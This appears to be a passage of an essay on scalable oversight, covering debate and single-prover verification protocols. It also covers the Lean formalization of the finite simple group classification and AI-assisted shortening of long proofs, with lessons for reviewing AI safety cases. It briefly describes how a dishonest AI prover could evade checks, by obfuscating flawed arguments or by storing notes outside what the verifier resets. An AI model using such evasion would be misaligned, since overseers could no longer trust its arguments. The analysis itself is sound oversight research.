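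Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only if a random search would find an argument's flaws, either because the argument is small enough or because it would fail only if it had many flaws. They believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

### Writing out the whole argument

Whether an argument is small enough to search depends on who is searching. A million steps is too many for a person but not for a computer, and Barnes and Christiano note that elaborate debates become unnecessary with enough computing power to check every step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed doubly-efficient debate for arguments that an AI system can write out in full but that are too long for a person to read.

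Alice writes the entire argument in steps that a person could judge one at a time. Bob goes through it and names a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, for an argument of T steps, honest debaters need to do only slightly more than T steps of work, and the number of human judgements does not grow with T. The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

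Obfuscation doesn't help Alice here, because Bob can check every step she writes. In the factoring example, Alice would have to write a line for each possible factor. Barnes and Christiano's number, known as RSA-2048, has 617 digits, so she would need about 10³⁰⁸ lines.

A second theorem allows for disagreement between people. Suppose Alice is reviewing the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study, claiming that three in four people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, a sample of people read the study, and Alice wins if roughly three-quarters of them see the flaw. The number of judgements needed is now proportional to K², where K measures how much a small shift in people's answers can change the conclusion. The method saves no judgements if K is larger than about the square root of the number of steps.

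Even when K is 1, the published protocol requires roughly 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Theorists seldom try to keep such constants small, and a formal version of the proof in Lean uses different ones. Still, even if the number of judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, it can be far more than anyone could collect.

Debate is a good way to check arguments of a few million steps when the judgements are clear-cut. An AI critic reads everything, and a person checks the one step in dispute. But a person has to be able to judge each step without the rest of the argument, and the debaters have to predict those judgements very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what to do when the full argument is too long even for an AI system to write, and what happens when people consistently answer some questions wrongly.

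### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol meant for arguments too long to write out. Alice breaks the claim into sub-claims as before, but Bob only estimates how likely each one is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues from there until a person judges the last claim. Alice scores points for showing that Bob's probabilities were wrong, and more points the further off they were.

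In the factoring example, Bob knows that one of the ten ranges contains a factor, so he gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. Whichever range she picks, the claim about it will probably be true, which makes Bob's figure only ten percentage points too low. At the next level Bob can be off by as little as one point, so Alice gains almost nothing from the trick.

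The main theorem has two parts. First, if Alice is honest, can answer every sub-question that comes up, and has an argument that is not too sensitive to small errors, then she can secure an average score of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ whatever Bob does, where d is the number of levels and ρ measures sensitivity. Second, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits her average score to at most that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error term. So if Bob plays well, Alice can earn a high average only by being right most of the time.

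Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and one factor in the bound is 2³𐞥 for q sub-claims. With ten sub-claims this factor is about a billion, so the theorem is useful only for arguments that branch a few ways at a time. It also applies to the average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee the right answer to any particular one.

The condition on sensitivity is called stability. A step is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose a conclusion needs all ten of its sub-claims, and one of them, chosen at random, is false. Each answer is wrong 10 percent of the time, but the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 10. Now suppose the conclusion is that most published studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be flawed to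 overturn it, so ρ is 4.

Bob can defeat an unstable argument whether or not its conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol cannot separate true conclusions from false ones when the argument is unstable. An earlier version of their paper defined stability in terms of the wrong probabilities, which made the main theorem incorrect. Three of the authors found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 version has the corrected definition.

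*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob either rejects Alice's argument as too sensitive or picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities calculated from how the conclusion depends on each one. He doesn't need to know whether any of the sub-claims is true. The guarantee holds for every question, and following the rules honestly is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. If Alice's main claim is false, a single run exposes this with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

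For the tree with ten branches and six levels, the number of runs needed depends heavily on how the sub-claims combine. If every claim needs all ten of its sub-claims, a run may catch a false main claim only one time in a million. Reaching 95 percent confidence would then take about three million runs, so judging every claim at the bottom would be less work. If each claim instead needs only six of its ten sub-claims, and Alice says that eight are true, then at least three of those eight must be false when the claim is false. Bob therefore picks a false one with probability at least 3/8 at each level. One run catches a false main claim at least one time in 360, and about 1,100 runs give 95 percent confidence.

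Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking people for judgements. Any such protocol needs a number of judgements that grows at least in proportion to ρᵈ. Shamir's theorem avoids this limit because its verifier has access to the exact workings of the computation, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could treat human judgement in the same way.

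Safety arguments tend to be sensitive to omissions, because a single overlooked route to a harm can make the main claim false. Adding safeguards to each known route makes that part of the argument more stable, but doesn't address a route the argument missed.

### Doing without the second debater

Debate also requires two systems of similar ability, at least one of which argues for the truth. Chen and colleagues find this assumption worrying, and in July 2026 they published protocols with a single prover. The main protocols work when the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same if a small fraction of the human judgements change. A false result then requires many false answers, so the verifier can catch the prover by comparing a random sample of its answers with real human judgements.

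*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work of checking a long argument by using the verifier's control over the computer that runs the prover, an AI system. The prover works out all the answers and encodes them, much as in a probabilistically checkable proof. The verifier then saves the prover's state, asks for one part of the encoding, restores the saved state, and asks for another part. The prover does not remember the first question when it answers the second, so it cannot adjust its answers to fit the questions. This fails if the prover can store notes somewhere that the verifier does not reset.

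As a test, Guan and colleagues used a small image classifier in place of a human judge. The verifier needed about 76 of the classifier's answers to check computations that used up to 67 million of them, and the chance of accepting a wrong result was at most about one in a trillion. The verifier needs an exact specification of how the answers combine to give the result. That requirement would be hard to meet for a safety argument in ordinary prose.

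Chen and colleagues suggest that people could make many tasks robust by asking each question in several ways, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against slips that vary from one answer to the next, but not against errors that most reviewers share, because a random sample of their judgements will agree with a prover that makes the same error.

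## How mathematicians came to trust proofs that no one had read in full

Group theorists had to decide whether to believe a proof far too long for any one reader long before computer scientists designed protocols for checking such proofs. They divided it into parts, reviewed the parts separately, and built later parts on earlier ones. For about forty years nobody could say how well this had worked. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math translated the whole proof into Lean and found mistakes that human reviewers had missed.

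### The enormous theorem

The proof is about groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. A cube has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same. Doing any two in a row has the same effect as one of the 24, and each can be undone by one of the 24. A collection of transformations with these two properties is a group. Finite groups break down into simple groups, which do not break down any further, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The group of the cube's rotations breaks down into four cyclic groups, which work like the positions of a clock hand and have 2, 3, 2 and 2 elements.

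The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of finite groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the list includes the cyclic groups of prime size and the alternating groups, which consist of the rearrangements of five or more objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The rest are sixteen infinite families called groups of Lie type, built over finite number systems, and 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no family. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

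Finding the finite simple groups was hard, but much of the difficulty was in proving the list complete. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

### Dividing the work

Testa (2026) explains the starting point in a set of lecture slides. Suppose the list is incomplete, and let G be the smallest simple group missing from it. Every group smaller than G, including those inside G, then breaks down into simple groups on the list. Each author could use this fact without waiting for anyone else to finish.

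The next idea was Richard Brauer's strategy of identifying a simple group by studying the centralizers of its involutions, which he promoted in a 1954 lecture. An involution is an element that undoes itself, such as a half-turn. Its centralizer is the set of elements that commute with it, meaning that doing the two in either order gives the same result. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every finite simple group, apart from the cyclic ones, has an even number of elements, so each of these groups contains an involution.

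The centralizer of an involution in G is always smaller than G. If it were all of G, then G could be broken down into smaller groups, one of them made up of the involution and the identity (the element that changes nothing), and G would not be simple. Because the centralizer is smaller, it breaks down into groups that are already on the list, and the task is to show that each possible centralizer forces G to be on the list as well.

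The 60 rotations of a regular icosahedron, which form a simple group, give a small example. A half-turn in this group commutes only with itself, the identity, and the half-turns about two perpendicular axes. These four rotations make up its centralizer. No other finite simple group has an involution with a centralizer of this form, so the centralizer identifies the group. A mathematician could settle one such case without knowing how work on the others was going, and everyone else could then cite the result.

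In modular review, different people check different parts of an argument, and each takes the stated conclusions of the other parts as given. This works best when those conclusions are easy to state. Feit and Thompson, for instance, proved that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning that the group breaks down entirely into cyclic groups of prime size. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a separate project to put several component theorems of the classification into Lean, could state this theorem using only notions already in Mathlib. A group theorist who cites the theorem is unlikely to misread it.

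Other components are harder to reuse. The Bender–Suzuki theorem is about simple groups with a "strongly embedded" subgroup, a smaller group inside the main one that satisfies a particular condition on involutions. Its conclusion lists three families of matrix groups, and *FormaTheoria* had to construct two of them before it could state the theorem. An author who cites the theorem has to be sure that they are using all these terms in the same sense as the people who proved it.

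### The missing case

Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but nobody had finished the case of the quasithin groups, which are small in a certain technical sense. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) tells this story as part of a history of how mathematicians have accepted proofs. Fukui is a forensic psychiatrist writing as an outsider to mathematics. In 1994 the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane remarked in passing that part of the classification was still unpublished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the quasithin case in 2004, in a proof of more than 1,200 pages.

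According to the mathematics magazine Plus, the repair took Aschbacher and Smith seven years, and many mathematicians had been sceptical of the announcement from the beginning. For 21 years, then, some people regarded the classification as a finished theorem while about a twelfth of its eventual proof was missing. To find the gap, somebody had to compare the parts the proof needed with the parts that existed. More careful refereeing of the published articles would not have helped, since every one of them could have been correct.

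Aschbacher wrote cautiously in 2004 that "to my knowledge" the new theorem closed the last gap in the original proof, and he qualified his remarks about the classification with "for the moment". Other group theorists were by then rewriting the whole proof in a more unified form. They were still partway through when *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) described their work.

### Axiom's audit

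Axiom released its formal proof on October 26, 2026. Over 24 days, its engineers and mathematicians had directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the formal proof follows the original, and that Lean's kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects each step, checked all of it. The team began by giving the agents a blueprint, a map of the theorems to prove and the sources to prove them from. A hundred mathematicians had been able to work on the original proof in parallel because it was divided into separately stated theorems, and this presumably let the agents work in parallel too.

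The kernel would reject any step that relied on a mistake copied from a published article, so the agents had to fix or work around each mistake that affected their proof. Most of the mistakes were minor, such as typographical errors, wrong entries in tables, and missing hypotheses.

A dropped hypothesis is more interesting than a typographical error because it can cause errors in later proofs. Suppose an author proves a result only for groups that meet some condition but omits the condition from the statement. Anyone who reads the proof will probably notice. But under modular review, later authors read mainly the statement, and one may apply the result to a group that does not meet the condition. Axiom counted the dropped hypotheses among the minor problems, which suggests that later authors had mostly applied these results where they were valid.

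Beyond the minor errors, Axiom had to resolve 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published record, about one for every 440 pages of the original proof. The company says it will publish a long list of errata in consultation with several of the group theorists whose work the classification depends on.

The audit has its own weak point in the definitions on which the formal statement depends. These run to about 5,600 lines, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Xena blog, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

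### The Unbalanced Group Theorem

The most serious deviation was in the published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps to show that no simple group is missing from the list. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) defines a finite group G as unbalanced if, for some involution t in G, O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G). Here C(t) is the centralizer of t, which is itself a group, and O of any finite group is its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. A normal subgroup is a smaller group that can be factored out of the group that contains it.

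The alternating group on seven cards, for example, is unbalanced. Let t swap cards 1 and 2 and also swap cards 3 and 4. Cycling cards 5, 6 and 7 doesn't affect the other four, so it commutes with t. The three ways of cycling those cards, including leaving them where they are, form a normal subgroup of C(t). Since C(t) has 24 elements, a subgroup of odd order has at most three, so this one must be O(C(t)). But the alternating group on seven cards is simple and has even order, so its own largest odd normal subgroup contains only the identity and therefore doesn't contain O(C(t)).

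Brauer's strategy of working out the whole group from C(t) is awkward for unbalanced groups, because C(t) contains a piece of odd order that does not come from any such piece of the whole group. The Unbalanced Group Theorem classifies the groups in which this happens, so that mathematicians working on other parts of the proof know when they have to deal with it.

The proof published in 1986 depended on an assertion that Axiom showed to be false by constructing counterexamples, so nobody could have filled in the step as written. The theorem is true, however, and Axiom proved it by a different route, using a new result in group theory that the project produced. A paper published with the formal proof describes this route.

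The error had lasted forty years. The flawed proof appeared three years after Gorenstein's announcement, and the error was still there in 2004, when Aschbacher wrote that, to his knowledge, the last gap had closed.

### How good was the human review?

Human reviewers let through 34 errors that mattered enough for Axiom to count them separately, and the theorem was still true. If the classification had needed all 500 articles, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of containing an error beyond repair, the proof would have had less than a 1 percent chance of surviving. It did survive, so fatal errors were probably much rarer than 1 in 100 articles in this literature, even though repairable ones were fairly common.

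One reason may be that experts are better at judging which statements are true than at writing flawless proofs of them. A group theorist who has worked with hundreds of examples will often notice when a claimed theorem conflicts with one of them, but may miss a false assertion halfway through someone else's technical proof, particularly if the proof reaches the expected conclusion.

After 1986, group theorists could cite the Unbalanced Group Theorem without going back to its proof, which contained a false assertion. Because the theorem is true, citing it could never have led them into a contradiction, however often they did so, and they had no reason to look for an error in the proof. Reuse can therefore be good evidence that a statement is true but almost no evidence that its published proof is correct.

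For someone who only needs the conclusion, that might be good enough. But reuse tests a statement only if a false one would eventually cause visible trouble, and that trouble can take a long time to appear. Émile Mathieu discovered the first five sporadic groups in the 1860s and 1870s, and Zvonimir Janko found the sixth in 1965. A mathematician in 1960 could have cited almost ninety years without a new one as evidence that there were no more, although 21 remained to be found.

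The audit doesn't show what fraction of errors human reviewers catch. Authors and referees corrected an unknown number of mistakes before publication, and Axiom had no record of those to count. Of the two large defects on record, people found the missing quasithin case themselves but overlooked the false assertion about unbalanced groups. Two examples are too few to estimate a rate. The classification also received an unusual amount of expert attention, and reviewers might have caught a smaller share of the errors in an equally long argument that fewer people cared about.

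### Four colours and stacked oranges

Mathematicians came to accept the four-colour theorem without anyone reading the cases that Appel and Haken's computer checked in 1976. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof in 1997, which also used a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq.

To accept Appel and Haken's 1976 proof, mathematicians had to trust programs written for a single theorem, where a bug might never affect anything else and so might never be noticed. Gonthier's 2005 proof relied instead on Coq's kernel, which checks proofs from every area of mathematics, so people who use it for unrelated work have many chances to discover any errors in it. Mathematicians therefore had much less reason to doubt the proof, even though it was no easier to read.

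The Kepler conjecture is a better test of refereeing, because a leading journal tried hard to review the proof and could not finish. Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than a greengrocer's stack of oranges, which fills about 74 percent. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof with some 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed a panel of referees. Fukui recounts that after years of work, the panel said it was only "99% certain" that the proof was correct and could not check all the computations. The journal published the main paper in 2005 with a caveat from the referees.

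In 2003, while the review was stalled, Hales launched the Flyspeck project to write a formal proof of the whole argument. The project finished in August 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that it took about 20 years of human work and produced about 500,000 lines of proof.

That was a great deal of work to remove the last percent of doubt, and few mathematicians with long proofs would have done it. By 2026, Axiom could formalize a much longer proof in less than a month.

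### The proof of the abc conjecture

Neither refereeing nor discussion among experts has produced agreement on one famous long proof, that of the abc conjecture. The conjecture is about whole numbers a and b that share no prime factor, and their sum c. The product of the different primes that divide a, b or c is usually larger than c, but not always. For 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is only 30. The conjecture is that large exceptions are rare, meaning that for any exponent greater than 1, c exceeds the product raised to that exponent in only finitely many cases.

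In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture with a new theory, inter-universal Teichmüller theory. In 2018, after discussing the proof with him in Kyoto, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap at Corollary 3.12. They thought no small change could repair it, but Mochizuki rejected their reading. The journal of Mochizuki's own institute published the papers in 2021. He is its chief editor, but a special committee that excluded him decided to accept them. By 2024, according to the blog post *A Report From Mochizuki*, virtually all experts had long since stopped believing the theory could prove the conjecture.

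Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, argues that both sides are partly wrong. Mochizuki's proof compares quantities from many different "arithmetic holomorphic structures", so it must establish that many such structures exist. Joshi thinks Mochizuki's definition is not precise enough to establish this. According to Joshi, Scholze and Stix noticed the problem but went too far in concluding that many such structures cannot exist.

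In 2026 both Mochizuki and a separate group turned to Lean. Mochizuki's April progress report, *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), presents skeletal Lean code for the step that leads to Corollary 3.12, and discusses formalization as a way to communicate the theory as well as verify it. ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA* (2026) introduced an international project to verify the theory, with researchers in Japan, the Netherlands and Canada. In July the project still could not settle the matter. Its members said in ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* that they would keep trying to clarify the remaining points of contention mathematically, in dialogue with Mochizuki.

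Modular review could not start here. A mathematician who wanted to take Corollary 3.12 as given and check the rest would first have to know what the theory's basic objects are, which is part of what the experts dispute. Lean may help even if nobody completes a formal proof, because writing a definition in Lean requires settling such questions.

### Proof as a social process

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other people read its proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use the result. Formal derivation, they thought, has little to do with that belief. They concluded that formal verification of computer programs could never do for software what proofs do for mathematics, because a verification would be so long and tedious that no colleague would want to read it, and so it would never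 go through this process.

The classification supports the first half of their argument, because mathematicians' confidence in it was well founded even though no one had a formal derivation of it before 2026. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) observes that no researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on, so mathematicians tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust.

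But communities have also been confidently wrong. The Italian school of algebraic geometry produced celebrated work between the 1880s and the 1930s, and its members presumably read, taught and used one another's results. Later mathematicians judged the school's foundations unsound, and Oscar Zariski and André Weil had to rebuild the subject on new ones. Some of the school's claims were also false. Francesco Severi, for example, assumed that a certain family of objects attached to a surface was always finite-dimensional, but David Mumford showed that for many surfaces it is not.

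In a more recent case, Vladimir Voevodsky realized that a major paper he had published long before relied on a false lemma. He also found that the main claim of another well-known paper of his was false. He thought such errors survived because nobody checks a trusted author's difficult technical arguments in detail. He spent his last years on foundations for machine-checked mathematics.

Formal refereeing is a smaller part of the process than outsiders tend to assume. Fukui cites the mathematician Melvyn Nathanson's view that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed, and interviews in which editors of leading journals said they judged a paper's importance before its correctness. Good refereeing does happen, as in 1993, when Nick Katz's questions as a referee exposed a gap in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it a year later. But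 few papers get a reader like Katz or contain a result that matters so much to so many people.

Mathematicians returned to these questions in 1993, when Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn proposed that authors label speculative results to distinguish them from rigorous ones. Michael Atiyah objected to the proposal's authoritarian tone. Thurston replied that the reliability of mathematics does not come primarily from formal checking. Jaffe and Quinn's label would have been useful for the classification between 1983 and 2004, and the caveat on Hales's paper served much the same purpose.

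De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were wrong about what formal verification could achieve. The Kepler conjecture is the clearest counterexample, since referees reached only 99 percent certainty and a formal proof that hardly anyone has read provided more. They wrongly assumed that people would have to read each verification. Fukui argues that acceptance is still social, but that people now examine the formal statement, the library of definitions and the kernel instead of the proof. Hales reports that Mathlib has more than 700 contributors and nearly 300,000 theorems. People read, criticize and reuse this library much as De Millo and colleagues described, which benefits every proof that builds on it.

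Some of the people who know Lean best are anxious to preserve this. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome large-scale formalization by AI but are deeply concerned about calls to do it as quickly as possible. They expect a badly done effort to waste resources at best and, more likely, to do lasting damage.

### Clear statements and willing authors

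Mathematicians could review the classification in parts because its authors shared definitions and stated their results in terms that other group theorists could use. Where they failed to do this, for instance by dropping a hypothesis, they introduced errors that Axiom later found. Lean requires the same discipline. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura, compares a mathematician who uses it to a program manager who "sets the architecture of the project" while people around the world fill the holes. Those people need not know or trust one another, because each hole has an exact statement and the kernel checks each proof they supply.

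Fukui's own experience shows how much a reviewer can gain from having the parts written down. Fukui had submitted a paper that argued, over about sixty pages, that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer said that proofs of this claim almost always contain a subtle mistake, declined to search for one, and suggested formalizing the argument in Lean with AI's help. Fukui had split the argument into cases by how many primes of a certain kind divide the entries. Lean accepted the cases with up to two such primes, but Fukui could not complete the step to more than two.

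The manuscript had shown that certain polynomials are not the squares of other polynomials, but its argument needed the stronger claim that they never take a square value. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number. To get any further in Lean, Fukui had to state the stronger claim as a separate hypothesis, and then saw that the paper did not prove it. Anyone who wants to continue the work can now start from that hypothesis, without reading sixty pages to find what is missing.

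Fukui took the reviewer's advice even though it was likely to expose a mistake, and several mathematicians in these histories did something similar. Hales spent more than a decade on Flyspeck, including nine years after the *Annals* had published his paper. In December 2020 Scholze publicly challenged Lean users to verify a central theorem of his that he was unsure about, and they finished in July 2022. A reviewer of a long argument depends on such cooperation, because the author usually knows best which steps are delicate.

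Mathematics as an institution does less to encourage it. Fukui cites research that found that published mathematics is no freer of error than other fields and that corrections are very rarely published. The American Mathematical Society's ethical guidelines make the author, not the journal, primarily responsible for correctness. An author who would rather not know about a mistake can often avoid finding out, unless the result becomes important enough for someone else to check.

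## How far long proofs have been shortened

On November 25, 2026, five days after Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis became public, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a much shorter version, about 76,000 lines long. They worked with Claude, the company's AI. The mathematician Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the shorter version proves the same five statements as the original and passed every machine check he ran.

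So the length of a first proof can be a very poor guide to how long the argument has to be. Other long proofs have shrunk too, though by less:

| Proof | First version | Later version | Time between | Means of shortening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, in Lean | 17.5 million lines | 76,000 lines | 5 days | Simplification across files, some new arguments |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions, in Lean | About 500,000 lines | About 200,000 lines | Less than a year | Clean-up of AI-written code |
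| Four-colour theorem | 1,834 map patterns | 633 map patterns | 21 years | A better choice of patterns |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 15,000 pages | About 5,000 pages planned, unfinished | More than 40 years so far | A single plan for the whole proof |

Somebody has shortened each of these proofs or made good progress towards it, so the table can't show how often such attempts fail.

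### How the Riemann proof shrank

The original proof had 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026). Volunteers first looked for code that the final theorem never used. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that deleting all of it would have saved only about 8 percent, and that the trimmed version never compiled. The final argument took up 6.6 percent of the proof. The rest built the tools for it, including a lot of established mathematics that Mathlib lacked. By November 26, further editing by volunteers had cut the total to 13.7 million lines, according to *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026).

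Sernau has described the method only briefly. He replaced definitions with what they stood for, which turned the proof into one long, flat argument. He then looked for simplifications and packed the result back into definitions. Suppose one file multiplies a quantity by 2π to suit its conventions, and another file with different conventions divides by 2π. A tool that deletes unused code will keep both steps, because the theorem depends on both. In the flat version, the two steps are next to each other and cancel.

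Some parts needed completely different arguments. Sernau gives the example of the material related to Vandiver's conjecture (a statement about number systems built from roots of 1), which the new version avoids. Claude wrote all the new code and documentation, while Sernau and his colleagues gave direction and advice.

The size of the reduction depends on what one counts. The compact edition has 76,000 lines excluding comments and blank lines, and about 113,000 including them. Sernau himself uses a baseline of about 15 million lines, which makes the new proof roughly 200 times shorter. He also released a readable edition with explanations and a guide, which has about 300,000 lines of code and 478,000 lines in all.

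After that, small edits did little to shorten the proof. By the morning of November 27, Dehaye says, volunteers had merged more than 2,000 further changes into the readable edition, but the number of definitions and lemmas that the final theorem depends on had fallen by only 1.5 percent. Dehaye thinks the effort is stuck and that only a bigger idea would help. An independent short version offers some evidence that such ideas exist. A developer who posts as jychang had been writing it with an OpenAI model, and had covered about 70 percent of the proof in 35,000 lines when Sernau's version appeared. At that rate the whole proof would take 50,000 lines, although the missing 30 percent may well have been the hardest part.

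Sernau could safely make drastic changes because Lean's kernel would reject any that broke the proof. A safety case written in prose has no such check, so each rewrite can introduce new mistakes. A passage that looks redundant may also be a second line of reasoning that the conclusion will need if the first one fails.

### Why the older proofs shrank less

Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas cut the list of patterns in the proof of the four-colour theorem to about a third of its original length. They also simplified the argument that every counterexample contains one of the patterns, using 32 rules where Appel and Haken used more than 300. But the border of one of the larger patterns can have about 200,000 essentially different colourings, so the new proof still relied on a computer.

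The group theorists Daniel Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon started rewriting the classification of finite simple groups in the 1980s. The mathematicians who first proved it had worked on separate pieces for decades without knowing the final list of groups, but the new team knew the list and could plan the whole proof at once. They expected to need about 5,000 pages. The series had reached that total by its ninth volume, counting Aschbacher and Smith's work on quasithin groups, and more volumes were still to come. Part of the length is deliberate, because they included more explanation in the new proof.

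The four-colour list was shortened about threefold and the classification will be shortened by less than that, while the Riemann proof was shortened 200-fold in five days. One likely reason is that the human authors had to write every page themselves, so they had already avoided much unnecessary work. An AI system can produce a million extra lines with little effort from the person directing it. Alpöge seems to have taken advantage of this. He first said that a prose version of his proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called the figure a joke, said he had made the proof long on purpose, and bet that "most is unnecessary in the end".

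AI-written proofs don't always shrink that much, though. Math, Inc. used AI to formalize the proof of the densest way to pack equal spheres in 24 dimensions, for which a short human proof already existed, and the code later shrank by only 60 percent. For the related theorem in 8 dimensions, Avigad and colleagues say the mathematicians running the original formalization project found cleaning up the company's code more trouble than it was worth. The mathematicians threw it away and wrote their own, still with a lot of help from AI.

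When an AI system drafts a long safety argument, the length is therefore weak evidence that the argument needs to be long. A reviewer can reasonably ask for a serious attempt to shorten it before spending months checking the first draft.

### The 200-terabyte proof

Some proofs have stayed enormous, including one about Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three positive whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². Ronald Graham offered a prize for deciding whether the positive whole numbers can each be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved in 2016 that they cannot. Such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for 1 to 7,825.

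There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers red or blue. That figure has 2,356 digits, so no computer could try them all. But choosing a few colours often forces others. If 3 and 4 are red, then 5 has to be blue. If 12 is blue as well, then 13 has to be red, because 5² + 12² = 13². One program split the problem into about a million cases by choosing numbers whose colours would have the most consequences, and it could split those cases again where necessary. Another program then showed that every case leads to a contradiction. The search took about two days on 800 processor cores, and the record of every step came to almost 200 terabytes.

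The three researchers also published a 68-gigabyte certificate, nearly 3,000 times smaller than the full proof, from which anyone can rebuild that proof. The certificate keeps the proof's division into cases, and a computer redoes the reasoning within each one. Rebuilding and checking the proof takes about 30,000 hours of processor time, so the certificate saves a great deal of storage but very little checking. Publishing only the programs and instructions for running them would take even less space, but it would bring a reader no closer to checking the theorem by hand.

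In 2017 Heule produced a proof ten times larger, at about 2 petabytes. It showed that 160 is the largest n for which the numbers from 1 to n can be divided into five groups so that no group contains a, b and a + b, where a and b may be equal. Nobody has ruled out a short proof of either theorem. The known proofs are long because they consist of a vast number of cases, and a new idea might handle most of them together.

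One proof that has been partly shortened concerns a conjecture of Paul Erdős. He conjectured that for any infinite sequence of +1s and −1s, and any number C, there is some d for which the terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on eventually add up to more than C or less than −C. In 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa used a computer to prove this for C = 2, and showed that the first 1,161 terms of any sequence are enough. Their proof took up 13 gigabytes. In 2015 Terence Tao proved the conjecture for every C in a paper of ordinary length.

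Tao's proof does not give 1,161, so it doesn't replace the computer proof of that exact figure. A general fact may have a short proof even when a precise version seems to need a huge one. Similarly, a developer may be able to shorten a safety argument considerably by claiming a little less, for instance that a failure rate is below one in 1,000 when the tests suggest one in 1,400. The weaker claim is still useful if it is enough for the decision.

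### How much longer formal proofs are

Most of the line counts above are for formal proofs, which spell out steps that a human author would skip. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) defines the de Bruijn factor as the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the human one. The factor is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who designed an early language for formal proofs in the late 1960s. In 2000 the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk compared compressed files for three examples and found a factor of about 4. A reader's comment on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* gives factors of around 1,000 for three recent AI-assisted formalizations in complexity theory. The commenter attributes this to the tedious bookkeeping Turing machines require, but another reader thinks heavy use of AI affects code size more than the subject does.

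Comparing lines of Lean with printed pages gives a rough idea of how unstable the factor is:

- **Classification of finite simple groups:** Axiom's 43.1 million lines correspond to about 15,000 pages, or roughly 2,900 lines a page.
- **Sphere packing in 24 dimensions:** the human proof has 17 pages. The first formal version had about 29,000 lines for each of them, and the shortened one about 12,000.
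- **Fermat's Last Theorem:** Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, as Avigad and colleagues recount. Wiles's paper and its companion with Taylor have about 130 pages between them, so this is about 100,000 lines a page.

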